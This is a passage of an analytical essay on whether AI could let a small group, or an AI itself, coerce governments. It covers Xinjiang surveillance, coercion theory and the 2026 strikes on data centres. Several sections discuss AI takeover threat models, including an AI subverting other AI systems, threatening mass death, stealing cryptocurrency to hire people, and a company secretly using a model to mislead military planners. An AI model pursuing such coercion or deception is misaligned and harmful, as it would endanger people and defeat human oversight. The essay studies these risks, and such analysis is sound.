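The officials were under threat too. Human Rights Watch found that the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and logged their location when they submitted information. The authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal, so failing to carry out the campaign could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities. An official who cleared a suspect therefore took a personal risk, which probably helps explain why so few did.

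The bulletin also reports basic errors of identity. Some of the people flagged had moved away, others had died while someone else went on using their documents, and some phones had no real name attached. The regional authorities responded by ordering officials to go from house to house.

Even accurate matching did not solve the problem. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed records of an app that police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones for about 50,000 files that police had listed as "violent and terrorist", and found matches on about 1,400 phones. It compared the files' digital fingerprints, so mistaken matches should have been very rare.

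But 57 percent of the roughly 1,000 distinct files the software matched were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran, and only 4 percent called for violence. (Counted by phone, 12 percent had common religious material and about 42 percent had something violent or gruesome.) The software worked as the police had asked, but they had asked it to look for the wrong material. A former detainee described a 60-year-old man who went to prison for six years after sending his daughter a recording of a religious teaching.

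This makes Xinjiang a poor example of selective harm. People could not reliably protect themselves by obeying, partly because they did not know the rules. A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said people were frightened because they couldn't tell which apps or web pages the authorities considered unlawful.

Fear still changed what people did. Many of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed avoided saying anything substantial when they communicated. In another leaked bulletin, reported by the Irish Times, officials claimed to have curbed communication within Xinjiang and with the outside world. People who don't know exactly what will get them punished can still reduce their risk by avoiding anything that might. A coercer that only wants silence can therefore tolerate many false alarms, but vague rules and arbitrary punishment would be much less useful for getting officials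 to carry out complicated instructions.

### How many people did it take?

The platform still needed labour. According to Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang's authorities had sent 200,000 officials and employees of state enterprises and public institutions to visit and monitor people regularly since 2014. That is about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives a similar figure for East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60.

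The comparison is rough, because the visitors in Xinjiang had other jobs and may not all have served at the same time. But it suggests that computers created work as well as saving it. Someone had to follow up every alert, and one official said that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so many investigations, but expected them to automate more of the data collection.

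Elsewhere in China, there is some evidence that AI can save police labour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of their new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Beraja and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether such AI reduces unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Police bought more AI after unrest, so comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the weather, because some conditions make local unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether such weather had less effect on unrest in prefectures (a level of local government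 below the province) whose police had already bought more AI.

Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather conditions that favour unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the amount of AI was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter smaller. When police had bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras together, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

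The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the analysis, but reaches the 5 percent level with all controls included. The researchers also say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

The larger difficulty in judging coercion is that protests can decline for different reasons. Some people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them, which would be a successful threat. Police may also have detained likely protesters in advance, which is prevention. Moscow police have both punished people for protesting and arrested them in advance. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system on the metro, to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them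 before major holidays, when they had not yet done anything. If past protesters face arrest anyway, staying at home protects them less.

The study found that facial recognition helps police suppress protests, which are public. It did not test whether AI can detect hidden disloyalty.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could shift monitoring work from people to machines, because they can read and summarise what earlier systems only collected. Page argues that a state could assign an AI agent to every citizen to monitor their online activity, conversations with AI and perhaps conversations with other people. The agent could look for early signs of disloyalty, then warn the citizen directly or report to the authorities. A direct warning would be a fully automated threat, though people might still be needed to enforce it if the citizen ignored it.

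At the low end, Davidson and colleagues project that one company will have a million AI workers by 2030. If those workers were watching East Germany, there would be one for every 16 people, and they wouldn't need sleep, whereas the Stasi had one person for every 60.

China is moving in this direction. *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the Communist Party is using language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that local authorities are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras. Police can then search footage by typing a description, and the software can analyse behaviour as well as identify people. According to ABC 17 News, Chinese companies are developing language models to monitor communications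 in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which could reduce the need for human translators. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from Human Rights in China describes private companies' tools for building detailed profiles of individuals and predicting their behaviour.

China's armed forces have similar aims. Recorded Future (2025) found that they want to use generative AI to make intelligence work faster, cheaper and more accurate, and that they have probably already bought some for that purpose.

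These accounts show that the tools exist or are in development, but give much less information about how many analysts the tools have replaced or how often the tools are wrong. Valentin Weber, who studies Chinese surveillance, describes officers in command centres watching screens of data that AI has sorted. In an extract published by DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, Weber writes that language models are now taking over the officers' remaining job of commanding and coordinating police units using that data.

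That would replace many desk workers, but someone or something would still have to go to the suspect's door. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to reduce the Party's dependence on human officers but argues that it will not make the population predictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause economic or personal distress. A model trained on behaviour before a crisis may be least reliable during one, when a coercer would most need to know who was still obeying. Better AI should still make many of the errors seen in Xinjiang less common. For example, a language model could recognise that a recording is an ordinary prayer, if the police wanted it to make that distinction.

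### Getting access and keeping it

Every system described so far belongs to a state that already controls the territory. In Xinjiang, police could order people to install an app, stop them at checkpoints and plug in their phones. The authorities had collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. Fortune (2025) reports that predictive policing in China draws on calls, payments, flights, post deliveries and water and power use, and that it allows police to threaten a suspect's friends and family. Moscow's metro system draws on passport databases and records from public services. A state can demand such records from whoever holds them, but a faction that has only made a threat would have to steal or buy them.

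Shulman's point about smartphones, in the interview with Patel, suggests that a group could also gain access to the sensors people already carry instead of installing its own. Patel illustrated how someone might do this with the example of Ken Thompson, who co-developed the Unix operating system and showed that a system's author could hide a way into the machines that ran it.

Such access would be valuable, but the group could lose it by revealing it in a threat, as with other secret capabilities. People can switch off their phones, and the manufacturer can fix the flaw.

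A state can send officials to look for people who switch off their phones, and the Xinjiang app had a screen for tracking those who had "gone off-grid". A group without officers would not know whether a silent phone meant defiance or a flat battery. If 1 percent of obedient people's phones were silent on a given day and the group punished silence, it would again wrongly flag 9,990 people in a million. Shulman expected satellites and other sensors to find anyone who wasn't carrying a device, but he was describing an AI that already had military control of the skies.

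This obstacle is more serious for some small groups than for others. A head of government's inner circle inherits the state's records, networks and police. The leaders of an AI company do not, but they may be able to read what customers tell the company's AI without breaking into anything, as long as staff and regulators do not notice and customers keep using it. An outside faction would have to get all of its access by hacking or bribery.

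An outside faction could still enforce a demand on a few people if their compliance was public. For example, it could tell thirty legislators how to vote and then check the voting record. But to make sure that none of them secretly warned the police, it would need to monitor their phones, families and staff, and keep doing so after they knew about it.

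## Why might targets refuse even a believable threat?

A target can believe a threat and still refuse, either because it expects the harm to come anyway or because it thinks meeting the demand would be worse than the harm. In May 2017, criminals linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on about 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. The criminals had already locked the files, so victims had no reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat. Yet a week later only about 300 victims, or 0.13 percent, had paid.

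Almost all the victims refused to pay the hackers, even though the demand was small and q_r, the chance of harm after refusal, was close to 1. The concluding chapter of Pauly's book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, attributes this to a lack of assurance. Victims had no reason to think that paying would get their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them. Some victims presumably had backups or could live without the files, so the refusals don't reflect a lack of assurance alone.

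### Strength makes promises harder to believe

Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more believable can make its promise of restraint less believable. Cebul and colleagues trace the problem to power. A stronger coercer is more likely to win a fight, so its threats are easier to believe. But it can also more easily make another demand later, and the target knows this. Power therefore raises both q_r and the chance of harm after compliance, q_c, and we can't tell from theory alone which rises more.

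They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If the United States refused, China would harass American forces in the East China Sea until they withdrew. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Participants also read about an earlier deal in which China and Vietnam had divided another group of islands. In one version China had kept to the deal for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

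Participants then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat after a refusal, how likely it was to harass American forces even after a concession, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table shows how each change in the story affected the average ratings.

| Average change | China is stronger | China kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No significant change |
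| Belief in China's restraint after a concession (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so participants became less willing to resist overall. A record of keeping its word made them about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat. These effects are modest, and they come from a survey of the public, who may think less about a coercer's next move than officials do.

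The result may also depend on how credible the threat was to begin with. The median participant thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make it much more believable. Cebul and his co-authors suggest that the result could reverse when a threat is already credible. Suppose q_r is 0.95 and q_c is 0.1. If the coercer becomes stronger and these rise to 0.97 and 0.3, the gap between them shrinks from 0.85 to 0.67. Most of the AI scenarios involve a coercer in this position, one that has already proved it can strike and keeps getting stronger.

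A small group that has to hurt people to prove its power may also make its targets less willing to concede. Cebul and his colleagues discuss Max Abrahms's work on why terrorists so rarely get concessions from governments. Abrahms argues that people infer a group's aims from its methods. If it uses extreme violence, they assume its goals are extreme too and don't believe a limited concession will satisfy it.

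### Why a sincere coercer may still punish

Coercers sometimes punish targets that have complied, even if they didn't plan to. Pauly gives three reasons. A coercer may attach one punishment to several demands, so meeting only one doesn't prevent it. It may have allies or subordinates who want more and can strike on their own. Or the concession may reveal something, such as a hidden weapons programme, that makes the coercer want to punish the target.

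Pauly applies this to the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, so the embargo was painful, and nobody doubted it. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered significant concessions. President Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two more conditions. Nomura offered more the next day, but the Americans ended the talks. When they reopened the talks in November, Nomura was again ready to comply, but on 26 November Roosevelt made ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war against a much stronger country.

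Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government. The case is useful mainly because the target moved towards compliance more than once, and each time the coercer demanded more.

AI could reduce some of these problems. A group whose machines always obey has fewer subordinates who might strike without permission. A group that has already read a target's messages could show the target what it knows, so confessing would reveal little. Pauly found that this helped with Libya, where American and British officials privately shared intelligence on the country's secret nuclear purchases before Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the programme in 2003. But neither advantage stops the group from changing its mind. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against Gaddafi, which Cebul and his co-authors describe as arguably a broken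 assurance.

### Giving in invites the next demand

A target may also refuse in order to avoid looking like an easy victim. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that states have to consider how a concession will affect their reputation, and that strong coercers tend to underestimate this damage. They could compensate for it by demanding less or offering a side payment, but their strength leads them to offer too little.

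In a later chapter, Sechser sets out the logic in a simple model. A coercer and a target dispute something worth 1. If the target rejects a demand, they fight, and the winner takes all of it. A target facing a single demand, x, accepts if

x ≤ p + c

where p is the coercer's chance of winning and c is what the war would cost the target. Suppose p is 0.5. A tough target, for which war costs 0.1, will give up as much as 0.6 to avoid fighting. A weak target, for which war costs 0.3, will give up as much as 0.8. The coercer doesn't know which kind it faces.

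If there may be a second dispute, the weak target has a reason to act tough. By giving in it would reveal its weakness, and next time the coercer would demand 0.8 instead of 0.6. So at first it accepts no more than

p + c_weak − δ × (c_weak − c_tough)

where δ is the value of the second dispute, reduced to allow for the chance that it never happens. If δ is 0.5, the most that the weak target will accept falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If δ is 1, it falls to 0.6, and the weak target is as hard to coerce as the tough one.

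The model also explains why strength can lead to failure. The coercer can make a modest demand that either kind of target would accept, or gamble on a larger one that only a weak target would accept. It gambles when the chance of facing a tough target is below

(c_weak − c_tough) ÷ (c_weak + k)

where k is the war's cost to the coercer. With k at 0.2, it gambles if that chance is below 40 percent. With k at 0.1, it gambles if the chance is below 50 percent. Cheap drones would reduce k. They make a threat easier to believe, but in this model they also tempt the coercer to ask for more, and more of its demands fail.

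Sechser's data on 210 threats between states fit this pattern. Targets complied fully in 41 percent of cases. States with larger military budgets than their targets succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those with smaller budgets. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons (18 percent), compared with 46 percent for all other threats. These comparisons don't account for how much each state demanded or why it chose its target, so they don't show that strength itself causes failure. Credibility still matters in these data, since threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded half the time, compared with an eighth of the time for threats without one.

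In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Sechser tested the reputational argument more directly on a similar set of threats, and found that states are more willing to give in when they don't expect further challenges. This is a problem for a group that wants to govern, because it plans to keep making demands and can't plausibly promise to disappear, as a thief who wants one payment can.

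Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the same refusals. In their view, the target refuses because it thinks the coercer will keep demanding more whatever the target does, not because it wants to build a reputation. If Sechser is right, good profiling by AI could make coercion more successful, because a weak target gains nothing by acting tough when the coercer can already tell it is weak. In his model, a coercer that knows exactly what the target will accept always asks for that amount, and the target always complies. If Cebul and colleagues are right, profiling wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't ease the target's doubts about the coercer.

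### When the demand is power itself

Some demands are so large that a target would rather suffer the threatened harm. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that powerful states often fail to coerce weak ones because policymakers mismatch their threats and demands, sometimes asking for concessions too severe for the target to make. In March 2003, for example, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam stayed, and the United States invaded.

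Patel objected to Shulman's example of a threat of mass death, arguing that a government might accept the deaths rather than lose power for good. Shulman replied that the government wouldn't face that choice directly. It could suffer certain death now, or leave the AI alone and go on living. It might then catch up later, or accept promises of good treatment that might turn out to be true.

One way to see what divides them is to split D, the loss from meeting the demand, into two parts. Let d be what the government gives up immediately, L the loss if it never governs itself again, and u the chance that complying leads to that. The government complies when

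(q_r − q_c) × H > d + u × L

Suppose the harm H is 100, q_r is 0.9 and q_c is 0.1, so the left side is 80. The first demand is only to leave some computers running, so d is close to zero. If Patel is right that losing power is worse than mass death, L might be 200, and the government complies only if u is below 40 percent. If L is 100, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Patel's objection is about L, and Shulman's reply is mostly about u.

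Shulman's reply is strong as psychology, since people facing immediate death have every reason to hope that their situation will improve. It is weaker as a forecast, because the AI would use the time to build machines that can survive without people, and the government's position would get worse as it waited. Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman assumes that the AIs have subverted all the other AI systems in the world, so the government would have no trustworthy AI to help it catch up. A government that understood this would put u well above 40 percent.

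If the plotters were human, other companies and countries would still have AI that worked for them, so a government could give in and realistically hope to recover. That would make it more likely to comply at first, but also to cheat.

A coercer might try to avoid the problem by making a series of small demands. In the running example, where the left side of the compliance condition is 40, a target would accept any one of ten demands that each cost it 5, taken alone. Together they cost 50, so a target that foresaw all ten would refuse the first. The method works best on people who don't see the pattern, or when each demand is made of a different person.

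Nations sometimes submit rather than fight. Schelling noted that the Danes gave in to Germany in 1940. The Finns, however, refused Stalin's demands for territory and bases in autumn 1939. According to Sechser, the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded. Judged by territory alone, refusing was a mistake. But the three Baltic states accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, while Finland stayed independent.

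### Punishment that stiffens resistance

Hurting people can also make them less willing to give in. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that threats and attacks provoke their targets, and suggestive evidence that the reasons include honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. In the compliance condition, an attack meant to raise q_r may also raise D, because giving in to someone who has just killed your colleagues is more humiliating than giving in to a warning.

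Pape's research on bombing, the best-known historical evidence for this kind of resistance, found that hurting civilians rarely produced concessions. In his account of Vietnam, the success of bombing depended on whether it could stop the enemy's military campaign. American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed, he argued, because the communists were mostly fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. The bombing of 1972 worked better because by then they were fighting a conventional offensive, which bombing could stop.

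Precise weapons might be an exception to this pattern. Bombing a whole city gives its people a common enemy, but if a drone threatens one official, the neighbours have little reason to feel attacked. But the official may feel personally insulted, and colleagues who expect to be next may unite in response.

### Iran in 2015 and 2026

Israel's campaign of calls and killings against Iran's leadership in 2026 is the closest example of a large test of precise punishment. Few Iranian officials can have doubted that Israel was able and willing to kill them, yet the government survived the first half of the year.

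A government can stay in power by conceding something else, so its survival is an incomplete measure of compliance. But the outcome shows that precisely killing much of a country's leadership doesn't necessarily make the rest surrender power. Much of the campaign was also brute force rather than coercion. Israel could no longer coerce the officials it had killed, and their successors learned only that Israel could kill whoever held the post. To learn that obedience was safe, they would have had to see Israel spare someone who had obeyed.

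The war is weaker evidence about AI, because Israel relied so heavily on aircraft and spies. If AI had done all the searching for targets, Israel might have killed more officials in the same time, but the survivors would still have had to decide whether an enemy would leave them alone. Faster searching would have made Israel more capable, but by then Iranian officials probably didn't doubt its capability.

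Eleven years earlier, in 2015, the same political system had given in to a different kind of pressure when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Pauly points to several changes that made the promise of relief more believable. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, so that Iran could settle one without the others. Legislation limited Congress's role in lifting the sanctions. Israel, which might have attacked regardless of what Iran agreed to, decided against air strikes at the time. Iran made the deal even though it had watched Gaddafi give up his nuclear programme and then lose power.

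The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that assurance caused the different outcomes. In 2015 the coercers asked for limits on a programme, while in 2026 Israel was encouraging a revolution. That difference in D might be enough to explain the outcomes, even if Iran trusted the other side equally in both cases.

### Could AI make a promise of restraint believable?

AI might help a coercer spare the people who obey. Accurate weapons and better monitoring would mean that fewer of them suffer by mistake, although false alarms would remain. This lowers q_c only to the extent that q_c comes from error. Greater accuracy would not reassure a target who fears that the coercer will deliberately ask for more.

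Threatening many people at once could also help targets trust a coercer's promises, because each of them can watch how it treats the others. Suppose a group would gain 10 by breaking its promise to one target, but expects to collect 1 from each of 100 others who will pay only if they trust it. Breaking the promise would gain the group 10 and lose it 100. An experiment by Cebul and his co-authors suggests that even one episode of good behaviour makes a promise more believable. But the incentive to keep promises lasts only while the group needs the others to comply. Once it has automated what they do, it can break its word without losing anything.

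Shulman was more optimistic in his interview with Patel. He argued that an AI with enormous resources could treat people well by using a small fraction of them, so its promise to do so would be "not totally unbelievable". The same could apply to a small group that owned an automated economy. But the AI or the group might also lose little by breaking its promise, and people with no power left could do nothing about it.

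A coercer could also build trust in stages. In the earlier example of a distrustful target, q_r was 0.5 and q_c was 0.35, so the left side was 15 and the target refused a demand of 20. Suppose the coercer divides the threatened harm into four separate punishments of 25 and first asks for 3. The left side for this stage is 0.15 × 25 = 3.75, so the target complies. If the coercer then leaves the target alone and the target's estimate of q_c falls to 0.1, the left side for each later stage rises to 10, and the coercer can collect the remaining 17 in three parts.

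This is close to what Pauly recommends when he advises coercers to separate their demands and lift each punishment independently. It works only if the punishment can be lifted in parts, which is possible with sanctions but not with assassination. But a coercer that planned to take everything would also begin with a small request and a show of restraint. In Sechser's model, the coercer uses the first demand to find out who is weak.

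The most ambitious idea is to let software enforce the promise, for example by programming weapons never to strike anyone who has complied. The target would then have to check that the group is really running that code, as it would with an automated threat. The promise is even harder to check than the threat, because the group can prove the threat by showing one working weapon, but to prove restraint it has to show that it has no other weapon, no other copy of the stolen files and no other AI that follows different rules.

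Somebody would have to inspect all of this, and if the target did it, the group would reveal its secrets to its enemy. An outside inspector would need enough access to find hidden machines and enough power to punish a broken promise, and such an inspector could also shut the group down. Promises between governments are easier to check and enforce. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba, and Pauly thinks this did more to persuade the Soviet Union to remove its missiles than the secret American offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey. An invasion is hard to hide, and the Soviet Union remained strong enough to respond.

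A head of government's inner circle could use the state's institutions to make its promises credible. For example, it could offer an opponent a formal pardon, which the opponent might trust the courts to uphold. But courts independent enough to uphold the pardon could also throw out the prosecution that the inner circle was threatening.

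## Can the targets strike back at the group and its machines?

A group that binds itself to punish refusal is gambling on how its targets will respond. Suppose success would gain the group 50, and a refusal would make it carry out the threat and suffer retaliation costing it 500. (These numbers measure the group's own gains and losses, so they are separate from the target's H and D.) If p is the chance that the target complies, the threat is worth making when

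p × 50 > (1 − p) × 500

so p must exceed 500 ÷ 550, or about 91 percent.

Threats between states generally work less often than that. In Sechser's data, targets complied fully with only 41 percent of them. Asking for less may not help. A target is more likely to accept a small demand, but if the gain falls to 5 and the loss from retaliation stays at 500, p must exceed 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that the group can't back down, that every refusal brings retaliation, that targets who comply never retaliate, and that the group would lose nothing by making no threat. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

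| Assumption | Chance of compliance the group needs |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 91% |
| Only one refusal in ten brings retaliation | 50% |
| The group can back down, losing 20 in reputation | 29% |
| Targets who comply still retaliate 5% of the time | 95% |
| Targets who comply still retaliate 10% of the time | The threat never pays |
| The group would lose 300 by doing nothing | 36% |

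A group that binds itself to carrying out its threat therefore needs a 91 percent chance of compliance instead of 29 percent, so the commitment is worthwhile only if it makes the threat far more believable. Plotters who expect to go to prison anyway have less to lose, so they might accept odds that a secure company or government would refuse. A government may well comply and then hunt the group down, as police do when a family pays a kidnapper.

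AI may make it easier to threaten more people, but each additional target also adds a chance of retaliation. A single official can seldom hurt the group, but can tell the police. If each of 100 officials independently has a 2 percent chance of leading the police to the group, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

### What the targets could reach

A group's members can be found at their homes, and the leaders of AI companies are public figures. The blog post *On AI Doom* describes an attempt to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail, which got no further than a driveway gate. A lone attacker could find Altman but not get past ordinary security. A state can do much more, as Israel showed by killing Iranian leaders. Governments that obey the law can arrest a group's members but not punish their families, so the members would have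 less to fear for their relatives than the Iranian leaders did.

Large computers are also hard to hide. Shulman told Patel that big server farms are identifiable, and that a takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phases. Part of the reason is that a large model needs many chips to hold it in memory. Shulman gave the example of an 80-terabyte model. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so running that model would take 500 to 1,000 of them. The chips also need electricity and cooling, and somebody has to supply and replace them.

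A group could rent computers instead of owning them, but then the cloud provider could close its account. Banks can also freeze its deposits when a government orders them to. Patel pointed out that opening a bank account takes a physical person and that the financial system is full of delays and rules. Shulman answered that an AI could steal hard-to-trace cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use it to hire people. He accepted that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a national army. That much money could pay for a few killings or a laboratory, so cutting off money is a better defence against a robot army than against a small, deadly plot.

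### Sabotage as deterrence

States could threaten an AI project in advance, to deter its owners from using it to seize power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the leading AI powers can already do this to one another. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

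Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly severe measures. A rival would begin by spying on the developers, then secretly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then bomb the data centres. Finally, it would attack or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. They think that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

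They also doubt that a project could protect itself by moving underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the site would be difficult, and expanding it later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

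The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to judge from the outside when the project has become dangerous. It may attack an ordinary business if it acts early, or be too late if it waits for proof. The punishment is also much milder than nuclear war. A developer that keeps backups loses months or years of work, which may not deter it if it expects to rule the world by succeeding.

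Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few signs, but a developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about the risk of trying again. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a state that proves it has access to a rival's computers may lose that access, as with the secret capabilities that Green and Long studied. Bombing is easier to prove, but a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe.

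Much of this matters less when a government faces a group inside its own borders. The government can search a building or cut off its power without risking a war, and it can get warrants instead of relying on spies, but it still has to know about the group in time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that MAIM only works if the most dangerous AI stays in the hands of "rational actors". They consider terrorists and other "rogue actors" too unpredictable to deter, so they propose keeping dangerous AI away from them by tracking where advanced chips go, preventing the theft of AI models and building safeguards into the models that remain available. These measures would help against an outside faction but would do little about a company's leaders, who already own the chips and the model.

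### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). These were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). They interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

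Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they were retaliation for Amazon's support of the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of this.

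The damage went beyond where the drones hit. Haranas quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Kahn explains that data centres depend on exposed cooling units and generators, and that their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground.

More attacks followed. The National (2026) reported that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain sites again on 23 March, and Tom's Hardware dates the last reported strike to early April. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that, at the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months.

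On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the data and computing resources held only in its Bahrain region. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the company could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates. AWS was still replacing the equipment and gave no date for reopening.

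A few drones can therefore disable a data centre for half a year or more. But most AWS customers had resumed work by then, because they had backups or could copy their data to other regions. A coercer renting computers on several continents could recover the same way if the cloud provider was still willing to serve it. But the provider could close the group's accounts everywhere, including in places the drones could not reach.

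The strikes also show that a much weaker side can hit a stronger side's computers. But Iran had its own drones and missiles, and few of the people a small group might threaten have anything similar. Most of them would have to depend on a government to strike for them.

### The June 2026 export controls

Without damaging anything, the US government has already forced an AI company to switch off its best models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad. The department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

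The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented". Such controls may become more common. In October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's wider arrangements for advanced models as a licensing system in practice, though the administration had not published its framework and it was unclear which models it covered.

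Anthropic had not threatened anyone, and it obeyed. A company whose leaders were trying to coerce the government might ignore such a letter, and could then keep running its models privately until somebody stopped it. The order also left Anthropic in possession of the models, so it could bring them back within three weeks.

But the government could then send orders to those the AI company depends on, including its cloud providers, banks, electricity suppliers, chip makers and staff, who may not share its leaders' ambitions. A supplier that ignores a lawful order risks prosecution. If the company replaced its staff with loyal AI, as in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, it would no longer depend on human staff, but it would still depend on the others until it could make its own chips and power.

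Cody argues that the June controls were hard to sustain while other companies offered similar capabilities. That is a good objection to a policy meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands. It is a weaker objection to controls on a coercive group, because the government would only want to stop that group from using its AI, and similar models in other hands could help the targets defend themselves.

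### Two million troops, mostly offline

A state can retaliate only if the group hasn't already disabled its forces. Steckler argues that disabling US forces would be extremely difficult. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of fighters, bombers and tanks and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is physically guarded, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection.

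Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million of equipment. He judges that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, including the drones, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Pilots still fly most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

He also expects this to change slowly, since the American military is notorious for keeping old technology. Some army units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler's longer paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants.

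War planning depends on AI more than the weapons do. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the American command responsible for the Middle East used Claude in the war with Iran, through Palantir's Maven system, and concludes that AI is now central to American warfighting. Kahn cites reports that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. A company that secretly controlled such a model could mislead the people who decide where to send the aircraft, although it couldn't fly the aircraft itself.

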